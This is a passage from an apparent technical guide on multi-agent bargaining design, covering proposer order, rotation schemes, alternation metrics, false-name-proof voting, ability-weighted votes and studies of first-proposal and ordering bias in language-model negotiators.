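Conditional threats can still succeed. Suppose agent 2 can choose X, which gives agent 1 a payoff of 2 and agent 2 a payoff of 5, or Y, which gives them 3 and 0. Without a threat, agent 1 can extract 7 − 5 = 2, the largest total payoff minus agent 2's best payoff. If agent 1 can commit to wiping out only agent 2's payoff from X, the largest total falls to 3 and agent 2's best payoff falls to 0, so agent 1 can extract 3. Agent 2 would lose 5 if agent 1 carried out the threat, but agent 1 gains only 1 by making it. This is better than a rule under which the size of the threat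 sets the size of the reward, but agents still have a reason to develop such threats.

If agents can't pay each other, a game can also have several ROSE solutions, and the agents are left to bargain over which one to use. The method has no version yet for agents with private information, and nobody has proved that its formula is the only reasonable one. The version for three or more agents averages over every possible order of initiative and is much harder to compute. With two agents and known payoffs, it is easier to apply the basic lesson that any agreement should give each agent at least what it would expect from a coin toss over who leads.

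### What trained agents earned

*Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bachrach, Everett and colleagues, 2020) tested whether agents could learn to bargain when the proposer was chosen at random. In each game, five agents had different weights, averaging about 6, and any team with a total weight of at least 15 could earn a fixed reward. The randomly chosen proposer named a team and a division of the reward. If every member accepted, the team collected the reward and the other agents got nothing. If any member refused, the game either continued with a new random proposer or ended with nothing for anyone.

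The agents trained separately, each on its own reward, over 500,000 games. Bachrach and colleagues compared their average payoffs with the Shapley value, a standard measure of a fair division. An agent's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the group of agents ahead of it, averaged over every possible order of the agents. For example, if three parties have 49, 49 and 2 seats, and 50 seats are enough to govern, any two parties can govern together. Each party turns a losing group into a winning one in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, even the party with 2 seats.

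The trained agents' payoffs were close to their Shapley values in most games. In the same position, a trained agent earned 20.3% of the reward on average, compared with 17.8% for a hand-written bot that asked for shares in proportion to weight and 18.5% for one that used the Shapley values. When some agents had much stronger positions than others, the reward was divided more equally than under the Shapley values. This was still true when the agents were given their Shapley values as an input, so they probably weren't failing to recognise a strong position. Either they hadn't found the best strategy, or constant changes in one another's behaviour kept them from finding it.

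Bachrach and colleagues found the exact solution for a case with two heavy agents and three light ones, all equally likely to be chosen as proposer. Over ten rounds, a heavy agent should expect 31.5% of the reward and a light one 12.4%, close to their Shapley values of 30% and 13.3%. The payoffs differ because the proposer can leave agents out. An equal chance to propose therefore gives equal payoffs only if the agents are equally useful as partners or everyone has to agree.

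These averages combine turns as proposer and turns as responder, so they don't show how much proposing is worth. In theory, it is worth a great deal in the last round, because any agent would accept 1 unit out of 20 rather than get nothing. A heavy proposer therefore needs to give only two partners 1 unit each and can keep 18.

In a second version, no rule chose a proposer. The agents moved around a grid, formed teams by standing on the same coloured patch, and each demanded a share. When Bachrach and colleagues started the agent with the largest weight further from the patches, its share fell significantly because the others had time to form a team without it. If a designer leaves the order open, speed or position may decide which agent gets the advantage.

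### Who names the first price

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate a supply contract, playing both buyer and seller. The two sides alternated offers for up to ten rounds, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. The buyer made the first offer in half of the 2,160 games between copies of the same model.

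Proposing first made almost no difference to the buyers' share of the gains, which was 54.1% when they opened and 52.8% when the seller did. Letting the informed side open did not help either. In theory, the agents should have settled in 1 round if the buyer went first and in 1.5 rounds on average if the seller did, but they took 2.97 and 2.99 rounds respectively.

Patience had a much larger effect than proposing first. Liang and Xu gave each agent a discount factor in its prompt and told both sides both factors. Buyers got 70.9% when their factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, and 40.2% when the factors were swapped. Theory predicts a wider gap, about 91% and 13%. Patience accounted for 90% of the variation in buyers' shares that the design explained, and the choice of first proposer accounted for almost none. But the design explained only 15% of the total variation, and that analysis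 left out which company had built the model. Buyers' average shares ranged from 40% for OpenAI's models to 70% for Alibaba's.

The ten-round limit makes this a poor test of Rubinstein's model, because the agent that proposed second also had the right to make the last offer. If both agents have a discount factor of 0.9 and complete information, the second proposer should get 66%. With the two lopsided pairs of factors, the deadline hardly matters and proposing first should be worth about 9 percentage points. These effects are opposite, so they may cancel out in an average near zero. The result is still useful for a designer, because it suggests that the prompt and the choice of model need more attention than the order of proposals. A company can tell its agent to act patiently even if delay is expensive for the company.

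Some price negotiations do show an advantage for the opener. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, had models bargain over a camera. The table gives the average price each buyer paid:

| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
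| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

Two of the three buyers paid less when they named the first price, but the third, Gemini 1.5 Flash, paid more. All three paid less when the seller's opening price was lower. This is anchoring, the form that first-proposal bias takes in price negotiations. Rubinstein's model leaves out anchoring because its responder judges an offer only against what it could get by waiting. So an agent can gain from making the first offer even if the turn-taking rule gives it no bargaining power.

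Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, measured anchoring more directly. They told sellers to open above their target price, and in a third condition they also warned the buyers about this tactic. Each condition had 322 negotiations over second-hand goods. A score of 0 means that the seller got its estimated minimum price, and a score of 1 means that it got its target:

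| Model on both sides | No instruction | Seller opens high | Buyer warned as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

The warning undid between a sixth and a half of the increase. Models trained to reason at length before answering were less susceptible. The instruction may also have made sellers bargain harder after the opening, so the first number may not explain all of the increase. Both price studies used older models, and a designer should repeat them on current ones before letting either side make the first offer.

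### Proposers who ask for too much or too little

A proposer can profit from its position only if it knows what the others will accept. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, tested this with three copies of a model, each representing a different group. One representative requested a plan, another made the only binding offer, and all three voted. In one game, the three groups would get a fallback of 41, 42 and 42 points if the offer failed. The second group's representative requested a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The first group's representative instead offered one worth 77, 33 and 71. The second group's representative voted no, so everyone got the fallback. Another plan, worth 57, 47 and 50, would have given the proposer's group 16 points more than the fallback and left the other two groups better off as well.

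This was typical of the model, Qwen3-Next-80B. In 60 games under unanimity, the group that stood to lose always requested a plan that would benefit all three groups. It got one in only 6 games, although two of the four available plans qualified and a random choice would have succeeded half the time. Voting did not cause these failures, since the voters approved every offer that benefited all three groups and the group at risk vetoed every offer that would have harmed it.

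When Ali then showed the proposer how many groups would gain under each plan, agreements rose from 6 to 31 out of 60. Both versions of the proposer were reminded that the offer needed three votes, so the reminder can't explain the difference. The proposer may have learned only to pick plans marked with a 3, but that would be enough for a designer. A designer could also put the requested plan straight to a vote. In these games that would have produced a mutual gain on every ballot, though Ali did not run it as a separate condition.

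In 12 games with conflicting interests, each played under two message conditions, GPT-4.1 passed 15 of 24 offers under majority rule but only two under unanimity. All 15 majority agreements left one group worse off than the fallback, while both unanimous agreements benefited everyone. The majority results resemble Baron and Ferejohn's prediction that a proposer will offer benefits only to those whose votes it needs.

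People who propose tend to take less than theory predicts, which may not be a mistake. Agranov and colleagues had groups of three students divide a prize by majority rule. In three-round games at the University of California, Irvine, theory predicted that the first proposer would get between 67% and 100% of the prize on average, depending on how much the group knew about who would propose next. When the first offer passed, first proposers took between 41% and 44%, and knowing the order in advance made no consistent difference.

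Agranov and colleagues found that complexity explained much of this. In one-round games at the California Institute of Technology, where students could easily see who would accept a small share, proposers who picked the weaker partner asked for 77% on average. With two rounds they asked for 69%, and with three rounds just over 50%. Voters also began to care about fairness as the games became longer. Given how people voted, proposers could do little better than offer one weak partner a roughly equal share. Concern for others can't be the whole explanation, because many of these offers gave the third person nothing.

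The bargaining agent in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) uses Rubinstein's formula but sets minimum offers to allow for such refusals. When it doesn't know how many rounds there will be, it multiplies both discount factors by 0.97 before calculating the shares. If its own factor is 0.9 and its opponent's is 0.5, the formula gives it 89% of the pot and its opponent 11%. But the agent never offers a human less than 37%, another AI agent less than 26%, or an opponent of unknown type less than 32%. If a refusal ended the bargaining, asking a human for 89% would earn more on average than a certain 63% only if the human accepted more than about 71% of the time.

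The different minimum offers also mean that a payoff gap may not come from the proposer rule, because an agent that reveals itself to be an AI gets less from this opponent than a human would in the same position.

### Fixed, alternating or random

A fixed proposer is reasonable when the agents' interests are close or when one of them can compensate the others. This saves time and lets the proposer use what it knows. But if the same agent proposes whenever the group meets and the others have poor fallbacks, that agent can keep nearly all of the gains. Better fallbacks help the responders, because each accepts only a proposal that gives it at least as much as its fallback. In the two-plan game, a fallback of 1.5 was enough to give agent 2 the larger payoff as responder.

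Alternating offers suit two agents that can exchange proposals quickly and with little overhead. If each round of delay shrinks the total by 1%, proposing first is worth only half a percent of it. A short, known deadline, however, gives an advantage to whoever proposes last. The designer can avoid this by giving every round the same small chance of being the final one, so that neither agent can wait for a guaranteed last offer. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 5% chance of stopping after each refusal, the effective discount factor is about 0.94, and the first proposer gets 51.5% of the total.

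Drawing the proposer at random is safest when agents meet only once, when the group is larger, or when a deadline is unavoidable. Each agent has the same expected payoff if all of them must accept and they have equal chances of proposing and equal fallbacks. Payoffs within a single encounter can still be unequal, and only side payments or turns over repeated encounters can even them out. Under majority rule, the draw should happen just before each proposal, because the first proposer is in a stronger position if the agents know the order early. All of this assumes that the agents keep the agreements they accept.

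Under any of these rules, the designer should have every agent play every position in the order on the same tasks, and record each agent's payoff by position. The designer also has to count each refusal at the fallback payoff. In Ali's games without the counts, an average over successful deals would have covered 6 games and left out the 54 in which proposing earned the proposer nothing extra. If payoffs typically vary by a quarter of the total from one encounter to the next, the designer needs about 400 encounters in each position to detect a gap of 5 percentage points reliably.

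If a gap appears, two more tests can help find its cause, both with the order kept fixed. In one, the designer has the first proposer start with a less extreme demand. If the gap shrinks, that points to anchoring, and having agents make independent private proposals before the first offer may reduce it. In the other, the designer reduces what agents lose by waiting. If the gap shrinks in this test, the first proposer has been benefiting from the others' losses from delay, and the better remedy would be to draw the proposer at random or reduce the loss from each round.

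## Rotating the proposer over repeated encounters

A coin toss over who proposes is fair on average, but it can leave one agent well ahead after a few encounters. In the two-plan game, where the proposer gets 3 and the responder gets 1, two agents that toss a coin before each of ten encounters have only a 25% chance of proposing five times each. If they alternate, each earns 20. Alternation is also efficient, because both agents follow the same plan as each other in every encounter and so earn the full combined payoff of 4.

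### What keeps a rotation going

Agents that discount later payoffs still do slightly better by going first. With a discount factor of d, the agent favoured first averages (3 + d)/(1 + d) per round and the other averages (1 + 3d)/(1 + d). At d = 0.9, these averages are 2.05 and 1.95. Tossing a coin for the first turn gives both agents the same expected payoff. Repeating the order 1, 2, 2, 1 narrows the gap to 2.01 against 1.99, because agent 2 gets two turns in a row to make up for going second.

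If the agents choose simultaneously, neither gains by breaking the rotation for one round, because an agent that picks its own favourite on its partner's turn gets 0 instead of 1. Insisting on its favourite benefits an agent only if it changes what the partner does later. Suppose both agents insist on their favourites and earn nothing until one gives way for good. At d = 0.9, the other does better than under the rotation if its partner gives way after at most four rounds.

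Breaking the rotation is more tempting when an agent can act first out of turn, like a car that enters the tunnel when the other has right of way. The partner's best reply is to go along, so the offender gets 3 instead of 1. The partner can deter this by taking some of the offender's later turns. With a discount factor of d = 0.9, losing the next turn reduces the offender's payoff by 1.8, which is less than the 2 it gained, but losing the next two reduces it by 3.26, which is enough to deter it. If the offender loses every later turn, its payoff falls by 2d/(1 − d²), which is 9.47 at d = 0.9 and exceeds the gain whenever d is above about 0.62.

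Learned agents make mistakes, so a short punishment is safer than a permanent one, which would let one agent propose every time after a single mistake by the other. The threat of punishment fails if the partner can't take the turns back. When one car always reaches the tunnel first, the other can only block it, and then both get nothing. Agents that seldom meet again also have little to lose from punishment. If each round of delay reduces payoffs by 1% and the agents have a 60% chance of another encounter, the effective discount factor is 0.59, too low for even a permanent loss of turns to deter an offender.

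### How equal totals can hide a monopoly

These three orders give each agent six turns over 12 rounds:

| Agent favoured in each round | Total payoffs | Payoffs after six rounds | Discounted average (d = 0.9) | Alternation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 1, 2, and so on | 24 and 24 | 12 and 12 | 2.05 and 1.95 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 2, 1, repeated | 24 and 24 | 12 and 12 | 2.01 and 1.99 | 0.66 |
| 1 six times, then 2 six times | 24 and 24 | 18 and 6 | 2.31 and 1.69 | 0.32 |

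The final totals are the same in every row, but in the last row agent 2 waits six rounds for its first turn to propose. If the agents stop interacting halfway through that schedule, agent 2 will have earned a third as much as agent 1.

The alternation score in the table is CALT, the main one of six metrics that Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *The Coordination Gap*, devised to measure when each agent gets its reward. Their reference point is perfect alternation, in which each of n agents wins exactly once in every n consecutive episodes. The metrics score every overlapping window of n episodes and average the results:

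| Metric | Score for one window |
|---|---|
| FALT | Number of different agents that reached the prize, divided by total arrivals |
| qFALT | FALT squared |
| CALT | qFALT times a factor that is 1 if one agent arrives per episode and 0 if all of them do |
| EALT | Share of episodes with a sole winner, times the share of agents that reached the prize |
| qEALT | EALT squared |
| AALT | Number of agents with exactly one sole win, divided by total arrivals |

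With two agents and no ties, a CALT window scores 1 if each agent wins once and 0.25 if one wins twice. The metrics differ more when agents tie. If six episodes are won by A; B; C; A and B together; C; and A, FALT is 0.81, CALT is 0.60, and AALT is 0.50 because it gives no credit to an agent that wins twice in a window.

CALT measures how regular the turns are, so a low score doesn't always mean an unfair order. The order 1, 2, 2, 1 scores well below strict alternation, but its discounted payoffs are more equal. A designer should therefore read the score alongside the payoffs.

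### Whether reinforcement-learning agents find the rotation

Papadopoulos and colleagues started from the Battle of the Exes, in which one agent gets 3 and the other gets 2 if they choose different actions, and both get nothing if they choose the same one. They tested a related game for any number of agents, the Honey-Jar Game. Each agent starts two steps from a prize, sees where the others are, and repeatedly decides whether to move or stay. An agent that arrives alone gets 100. If several arrive together, each gets a much smaller fixed reward, but if every agent does, they all get nothing. Agents that don't arrive get nothing, so even the two-agent version differs from the Battle of the Exes.

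The learners used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth in each situation and increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate. The results below are for agents that could also see who had won the previous episode. The last column gives the number of perfectly rotating agents that would produce the same score if the rest of the group never won.

| Agents | CALT, random play | CALT, Q-learning | Equivalent rotating agents |
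|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.486 | 0.322 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 0.359 | 0.142 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 0.243 | 0.062 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 0.147 | 0.047 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 0.111 | 0.048 | 2.19 |

The Q-learners alternated less than random agents at every group size, concentrating wins that random play would have spread more evenly. The gap narrows in the largest groups mainly because random agents also score close to zero there.

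The usual payoff ratio, the lowest total payoff divided by the highest, barely reflected this. With five agents it was 0.962, even though CALT was 74% below random play. The ratio leaves out any agent that earned nothing, so two agents that share every win and shut out a third can score a perfect 1. Small rewards for ties also even out the totals without anyone taking turns. Efficiency, the share of the maximum reward that the group collects, can't distinguish a rotation from a monopoly either. It did indicate a problem here, though, because the learners' highest efficiency was 0.677, while two random agents reached 0.818. It is therefore worth comparing any of these measures with random play.

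Alternation rose early in training, while the agents were still trying out actions, and then fell below the random level as their behavior settled. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that an agent can't connect giving way now with winning several episodes later. Standard Q-learning counts no reward after an episode ends, so an agent would have no reason to value getting its turn in a later episode.

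Another version of the agents saw only positions, and with ten agents its EALT was 92% below random play. Papadopoulos and colleagues write that these agents could in principle represent a rotation, but this seems wrong for a fixed policy. Every episode starts from the same positions, so agents that always respond to them the same way will produce the same winner. Agents that remember the last winner can rotate, since each only has to move after the agent ahead of it in the order has won, so their failure to rotate is more informative.

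However, this failure involved only one learning method with one set of training settings. A neural-network version did no better with three agents, scoring 0.126, but the researchers tried only one configuration. They also cite a 2018 study by Gasparrini and Sanchez-Fibla in which two reinforcement learners learned to alternate in the Battle of the Exes. Those agents could see each other approach, and their rewards gave extra weight to losses.

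### Language models that switch in step

Agents can change their actions every round without taking turns. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small open models play four games for ten rounds each. In one, Snowdrift, both agents get 3 if they both choose A and 0 if they both choose B. If they choose differently, the one that picks B gets 5 and the other gets 1. Agents that take turns choosing B average 3 each, the same as if both always chose A. Agents that switch together between A and B every round average only 1.5 each.

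Without messages, both agents switched after every round in 583 of 600 Qwen 2.5 7B pairs. In 514 of those pairs they switched in step, so only 69 pairs took turns. Granite 3.3 8B behaved similarly. Both agents switched after every round in 526 of 599 pairs, and 419 of those pairs switched in step. The other two models, Gemma 2 9B and Falcon 3 7B, switched only about half the time in this game.

Reciprocity doesn't explain why the agents switched actions at the same time. If two agents start with the same action and copy each other's last move, they never switch. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may avoid repeating their own last answer, but did not test this. If so, giving the two agents different first actions might be enough to make them take turns.

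In another condition, each agent wrote one non-binding sentence before every round, and both saw the messages before acting. Qwen's switching rate in Snowdrift fell from 99.5% to 12.6%, and its average payoff rose from 1.70 to 2.92 because it settled on A, which it chose 92% of the time. The messages produced a stable joint action instead of a rotation. Taking turns requires the agents to choose different actions every round, but across all four models they did so in 18% of Snowdrift rounds, down from 27%.

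This works in Snowdrift because the stable outcome gives both agents the same payoff. The two-plan game has no stable outcome with equal payoffs, so a pair that settled on one plan would leave the same agent with a payoff of 1 every time. Messages may not help agents choose the same plan in games of this kind. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), Llama 4 agents playing the Battle of the Sexes in English or Arabic often got slightly higher payoffs without messages, especially in one-shot games.

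Agents can match reliably even if one always gives way, so a high matching rate does not show that they share the better outcome. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet approached perfect matching in the repeated Battle of the Sexes, while Llama 3.1 405B stayed largely uncoordinated. Lasting alternation also seems rare when agents negotiate at length. Yao and colleagues found it in only 2.2% of the four-round resource games they checked for it.

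### GPT-4 and people

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the two options in a ten-round Battle of the Sexes. When both players chose the same option, the one who preferred it got 10 points and the other got 7. GPT-4 kept choosing its preferred option, so the two matched in only half the rounds and GPT-4 scored 50 points, compared with the 85 it would have scored by following the rotation.

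GPT-4 could recognise the pattern. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the program's next move, it did so correctly from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 if it was only observing the game. When they had it predict the other player's move before choosing its own, it began to alternate from round 5, but it matched the program in 80% of rounds as player 1 and in only 30% as player 2.

Two copies of the alternating program never matched, because each opened with the option the other preferred and then switched every round. An agent that follows its own alternating pattern can therefore fail completely, even with a partner that is just as willing to share.

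People often settle into turn-taking in such games. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Hawkins and Goldstone in which people played the Battle of the Exes. Players took turns much more often when they moved gradually towards their choices and could watch each other approach, and some pairs alternated almost perfectly. The Honey-Jar agents could also watch each other approach, so seeing the other player's movements isn't enough to produce turn-taking.

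Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play against GPT-4. In the Battle of the Sexes, people scored higher and chose the same option as GPT-4 more often when they faced the version that predicted their move before choosing its own. GPT-4 is now an old model, and Lorè and colleagues tested only small ones, so designers can't assume that current models would fail in the same way.

### Setting up the rotation

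On this evidence, a designer who can impose a rotation should do so. In the simplest rule, agents propose in a fixed order and check a shared log to see who proposed last. If each agent keeps its own count instead, one missed encounter can leave them disagreeing about whose turn it is. Agents with different owners may not share a log, in which case they have to learn or negotiate the rotation. Training agents to rotate should let each one see who proposed recently, and each episode should cover many encounters so that future turns affect the agent's reward.

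Longer turns save time if every new proposer has to catch up on the task. If each handover loses the pair 1 of the 4 it would otherwise earn in that round, changing proposers every round leaves an average of 3, and changing every five rounds leaves 3.8. But longer turns favour whoever goes first. At d = 0.9 and without handover losses, five-round turns give the first agent 2.26 and the second 1.74, and ten-round turns give them 2.48 and 1.52. Longer turns also give agents more reason to break the rotation. If an agent can seize a whole turn before its partner responds, the threat of losing all its later turns deters it when turns last four rounds but not five.

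When stakes vary, agents with equal numbers of turns can get very unequal payoffs. Suppose every odd-numbered round of the two-plan game is worth ten times as much as usual. Under strict alternation, agent 1 proposes in all the large rounds and averages 15.5, while agent 2 averages 6.5. The agents can keep separate rotations for large and small rounds, which gives each an average of 11. An unusually large round can also break an otherwise stable rotation. At d = 0.9, an agent that forfeits all later turns at normal stakes loses 9.47, so it gains by seizing a round if the stakes are at least about five times the usual. The designer can assign such rounds by lottery and have the controller enforce the result.

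Another rule lets the agent with the lowest total payoff propose next. This handles stakes of any size, but it gives agents a reason to understate what they earned and rewards those that propose bad plans. It also works less well when the agents value the same round differently. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite a proof by Elkind and colleagues (2025) that, in general, no division can be both efficient and nearly free of envy at every point in time.

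Agents that join late need a starting position. If the rule gives the next turn to whoever has had the fewest, an agent that joins two others after they have had ten turns each will propose ten times in a row. Starting the newcomer with a count of ten avoids this. In a fixed order, the newcomer can join at the back of the queue. The record should belong to the owner rather than the agent, because otherwise an owner could erase a penalty by replacing its agent with a new copy.

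An agent that is about to leave has an incentive to propose out of turn because it has no future turns to lose. A deposit that it gets back only if it has followed the rotation can replace the threat of losing future turns. In the two-plan game, the deposit has to be worth more than 2, the most an agent can gain by proposing once out of turn.

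## Deciding when agents should not count equally

A rotation that gives every agent the same number of turns is easy to run. The designer needs only a list of the agents, not a measure of their abilities, and can tell each owner that their agent has the same rights as the others.

Equal weight also guards against backing the wrong agent. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, had four models answer test questions alone and then as a group with one vote each:

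| Test | Best single model | Claude Sonnet 4 (weakest) | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 85.9% | 68.2% | 87.4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | GPT-5, 87.4% | 63.6% | 88.0% |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 69.6% | 62.8% | 68.3% |

The group never clearly beat the best model, but the best model varied by benchmark. Gemini scored only 66.0% on IFEval, so a designer who let it decide everything because of its science score would have lost 22 points on that benchmark.

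Equal rights don't guarantee equal results, however. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded employees' belongings on their behalf. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that people whose agents ran on weaker models got worse deals and didn't notice.

### Copies and false names

Under unanimity, an agent's expected share of the gains equals its probability of being chosen to propose. If three owners enter one agent each and all agents are equally likely to propose, each owner expects 1/3. If one owner enters a second copy, it has two of the four agents and expects 1/2. With ten copies, it expects 5/6. If all three owners enter two copies each, each owner again expects 1/3, but every proposal now needs six acceptances. Majority rule is even more vulnerable to copying, because an owner with three copies against two other agents can pass any proposal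 and block all others.

A mechanism is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by taking part under several identities. Makoto Yokoo and colleagues developed the idea for internet auctions in the early 2000s. Selling a single turn to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid is false-name-proof, because an owner's extra bids can raise the price that owner pays but never lower it.

Selling two turns together can break this property. Under a common extension of the second-price rule, each winner pays the value that the other bidders lose because it takes part. Suppose a rival bids 10 for the pair of turns, and an owner enters two agents that each bid 10 for one turn. The two agents win because their bids total 20. If either agent were removed, the remaining bidders could get a total value of at most 10. They already get 10 when that agent takes part, so each agent pays nothing.

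A vote between two plans is false-name-proof if the group adopts a plan only when every vote is for it and otherwise tosses a coin. An agent that casts extra votes for its preferred plan then changes nothing, but one dissenter among a hundred agents leaves the decision to the coin.

Giving weight to principals, the people or companies the agents act for, is usually more practical. Each principal gets an equal recognition probability and divides it among its agents, so two copies get 1/6 each in the three-owner example. Owners can still run as many agents as the work needs. But the designer has to know who owns each agent, and an owner might register a second company. A registration fee can discourage this. The second identity raises the owner's share by 1/6 of the total, so a fee above that amount makes registering it unprofitable for a single encounter. If the identity lasts for a hundred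 encounters, the fee has to exceed the combined gains from all of them.

### Unequal ability

When agents share a goal, equal votes can waste what the ablest agent knows. Suppose three agents choose between two plans, only one of which is right. They are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if the ablest agent is right and at least one other agrees, or if the ablest is wrong and both others are right:

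0.9 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.756 + 0.036 = 0.792.

The vote is therefore right 79.2% of the time, well below the 90% that the ablest agent achieves alone.

Bayes' rule gives the best weights. If both plans are equally likely at the start, a vote from an agent that is right with probability p multiplies the odds in favour of its plan by p/(1 − p). Independent votes multiply the odds one after another, so their logarithms add up, and each agent's weight should be

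w = ln(p/(1 − p)).

An agent that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. An agent that is right 50% of the time gets zero. Below 50% the weight is negative, so the agent's vote counts against the plan it supports.

In the example, the two weaker agents have a combined weight of 0.81, so the weighted vote always follows the strongest agent and is right 90% of the time. Six such weaker agents would all have to agree to outvote it. In a group with one strong agent and six weak ones, equal voting is right 79.3% of the time and weighted voting 90.1%.

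Ties aside, weighting the votes of three agents either makes no difference or gives one agent the whole decision. For example, if the agents are right 80%, 70% and 70% of the time, their weights are 1.39, 0.85 and 0.85. Any two outweigh the third, so the weighted vote is the same as an ordinary majority vote, which is right 82.6% of the time.

### Shared errors

These calculations assume that the agents make mistakes independently. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. If they instead answer as one agent in half of all cases and independently in the rest, the vote is right only 74.2% of the time. Adding more agents of this kind could never raise it above 85%, because the group would still have a single agent's 70% chance in half the cases.

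The science test in Tian and colleagues shows that real models' errors are far from independent. The group of four agents got about 25 of 198 questions wrong. At least one agent had the right answer on 16 of these, and at least two did on five of the 16. All four were wrong on the other nine. If their errors were independent at the accuracies they showed alone, all four would have been wrong on only about 0.2 questions, and a majority vote among the three strongest models would have reached about 94%, compared with the group's 87.4%. Some of the shared errors may have come from the discussion, since agents could see one another's answers and revise their own.

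Agents may also succeed and fail together because some questions are harder for all of them. According to *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026), features such as a prompt's difficulty or type account for much of this tendency in models. Suppose three agents are right 90% of the time on easy questions and 50% on hard ones, and half the questions are hard. Their majority vote is right 73.6% of the time, even if their errors are independent within each group of questions. Voting adds nothing on the hard questions in this example, so a designer who measures ability should measure it separately for each type of task.

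Log-odds weights overcount agents that share errors. Two copies of a model that is right 80% of the time have a combined weight of 2.77 and outvote an agent that is right 90% of the time. But if the copies always agree, the second adds no evidence, and the pair should have a weight of 1.39.

Weighting by ability can also lead a group to reject a correct answer from a weaker agent. In one case, the models had to determine how many of several stars a telescope instrument could detect. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest model, correctly answered two, because the brightest star would saturate the detector. The other models all answered three stars, and the group chose Gemini's answer for its thorough reasoning.

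### What agents see when they vote

In that study, the agents normally voted without knowing who had written each answer or how others had voted. Tian and colleagues then revealed one of these at a time:

| Measure | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Authors: GPT-5's votes for its own answer | 81.0% | 88.4% |
| Authors: tasks where GPT-5's answer won | 29.8% | 40.9% |
| Authors: tasks where no answer got a majority | 14.1% | 23.2% |
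| Running tally: tasks where the answer with the first vote won | 54.1% | 67.8% |

When agents could see who wrote each answer, every deadlocked vote involved at least one agent that had voted for its own. A visible tally gives the first vote extra weight, because later agents cite the existing majority as a reason to join it. GPT-5's answers had a 40% chance of winning after getting the first vote when the tally was hidden, and an 80% chance when it was visible. These comparisons measured how agents voted, not whether the group became less accurate, but hiding both authorship and the tally takes almost no effort.

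### When the fastest agent wins

A first-come, first-served rule favors faster agents. It can arise without anyone choosing it, if the agent receiving proposals accepts the first one that looks good enough.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which assistant agents bought meals or building work for customers. Each assistant could search a list of businesses, question their agents, receive proposals and pay for one. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. If a purchase met every requirement, its value to the customer was twice the items' average price, minus the amount paid. Otherwise, the customer lost the money paid. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

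Assistants using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total for customers when they received the three best matches for each request. But when the researchers raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, the customers' total fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses.

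Two further tests separated the effect of list position from that of arrival order. In the list test, three identical businesses swapped places in the search results. The leading models chose each position about equally often, but the small Qwen3 4B picked the business listed third in 57.1% of restaurant searches and 66.7% of contractor searches.

Order of arrival mattered far more. Across models and markets, assistants that bought anything chose the first proposal 60–100% of the time. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a post about the study, gives these rates:

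| Assistant's model | First proposal | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 80.0% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

GPT-4.1 had the weakest bias, choosing the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. The percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each test had only about 15 purchases per model. Even so, the 95% confidence interval for 9 out of 15 is about 36–80%, entirely above the one third expected by chance.

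Bansal and colleagues conclude that businesses would gain more from answering quickly than from improving what they offer. The bias toward the first proposal is clear, but how much harm it does is less clear. If the businesses were as alike as those in the list test, an assistant lost nothing by taking the first proposal and saved the time it would have spent waiting. Taking the first proposal does harm when early proposals are worse, which the researchers suggest is why longer search results led to worse outcomes. A stronger test would make the third proposal clearly better and count how often the assistant waits for it.

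Tests of newer models mostly concern list position. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models thousands of choices between real New York hotels, with each pair shown in both orders. Five small or older models picked the first hotel listed 88–100% of the time. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and its smaller versions, responded to differences between the hotels.

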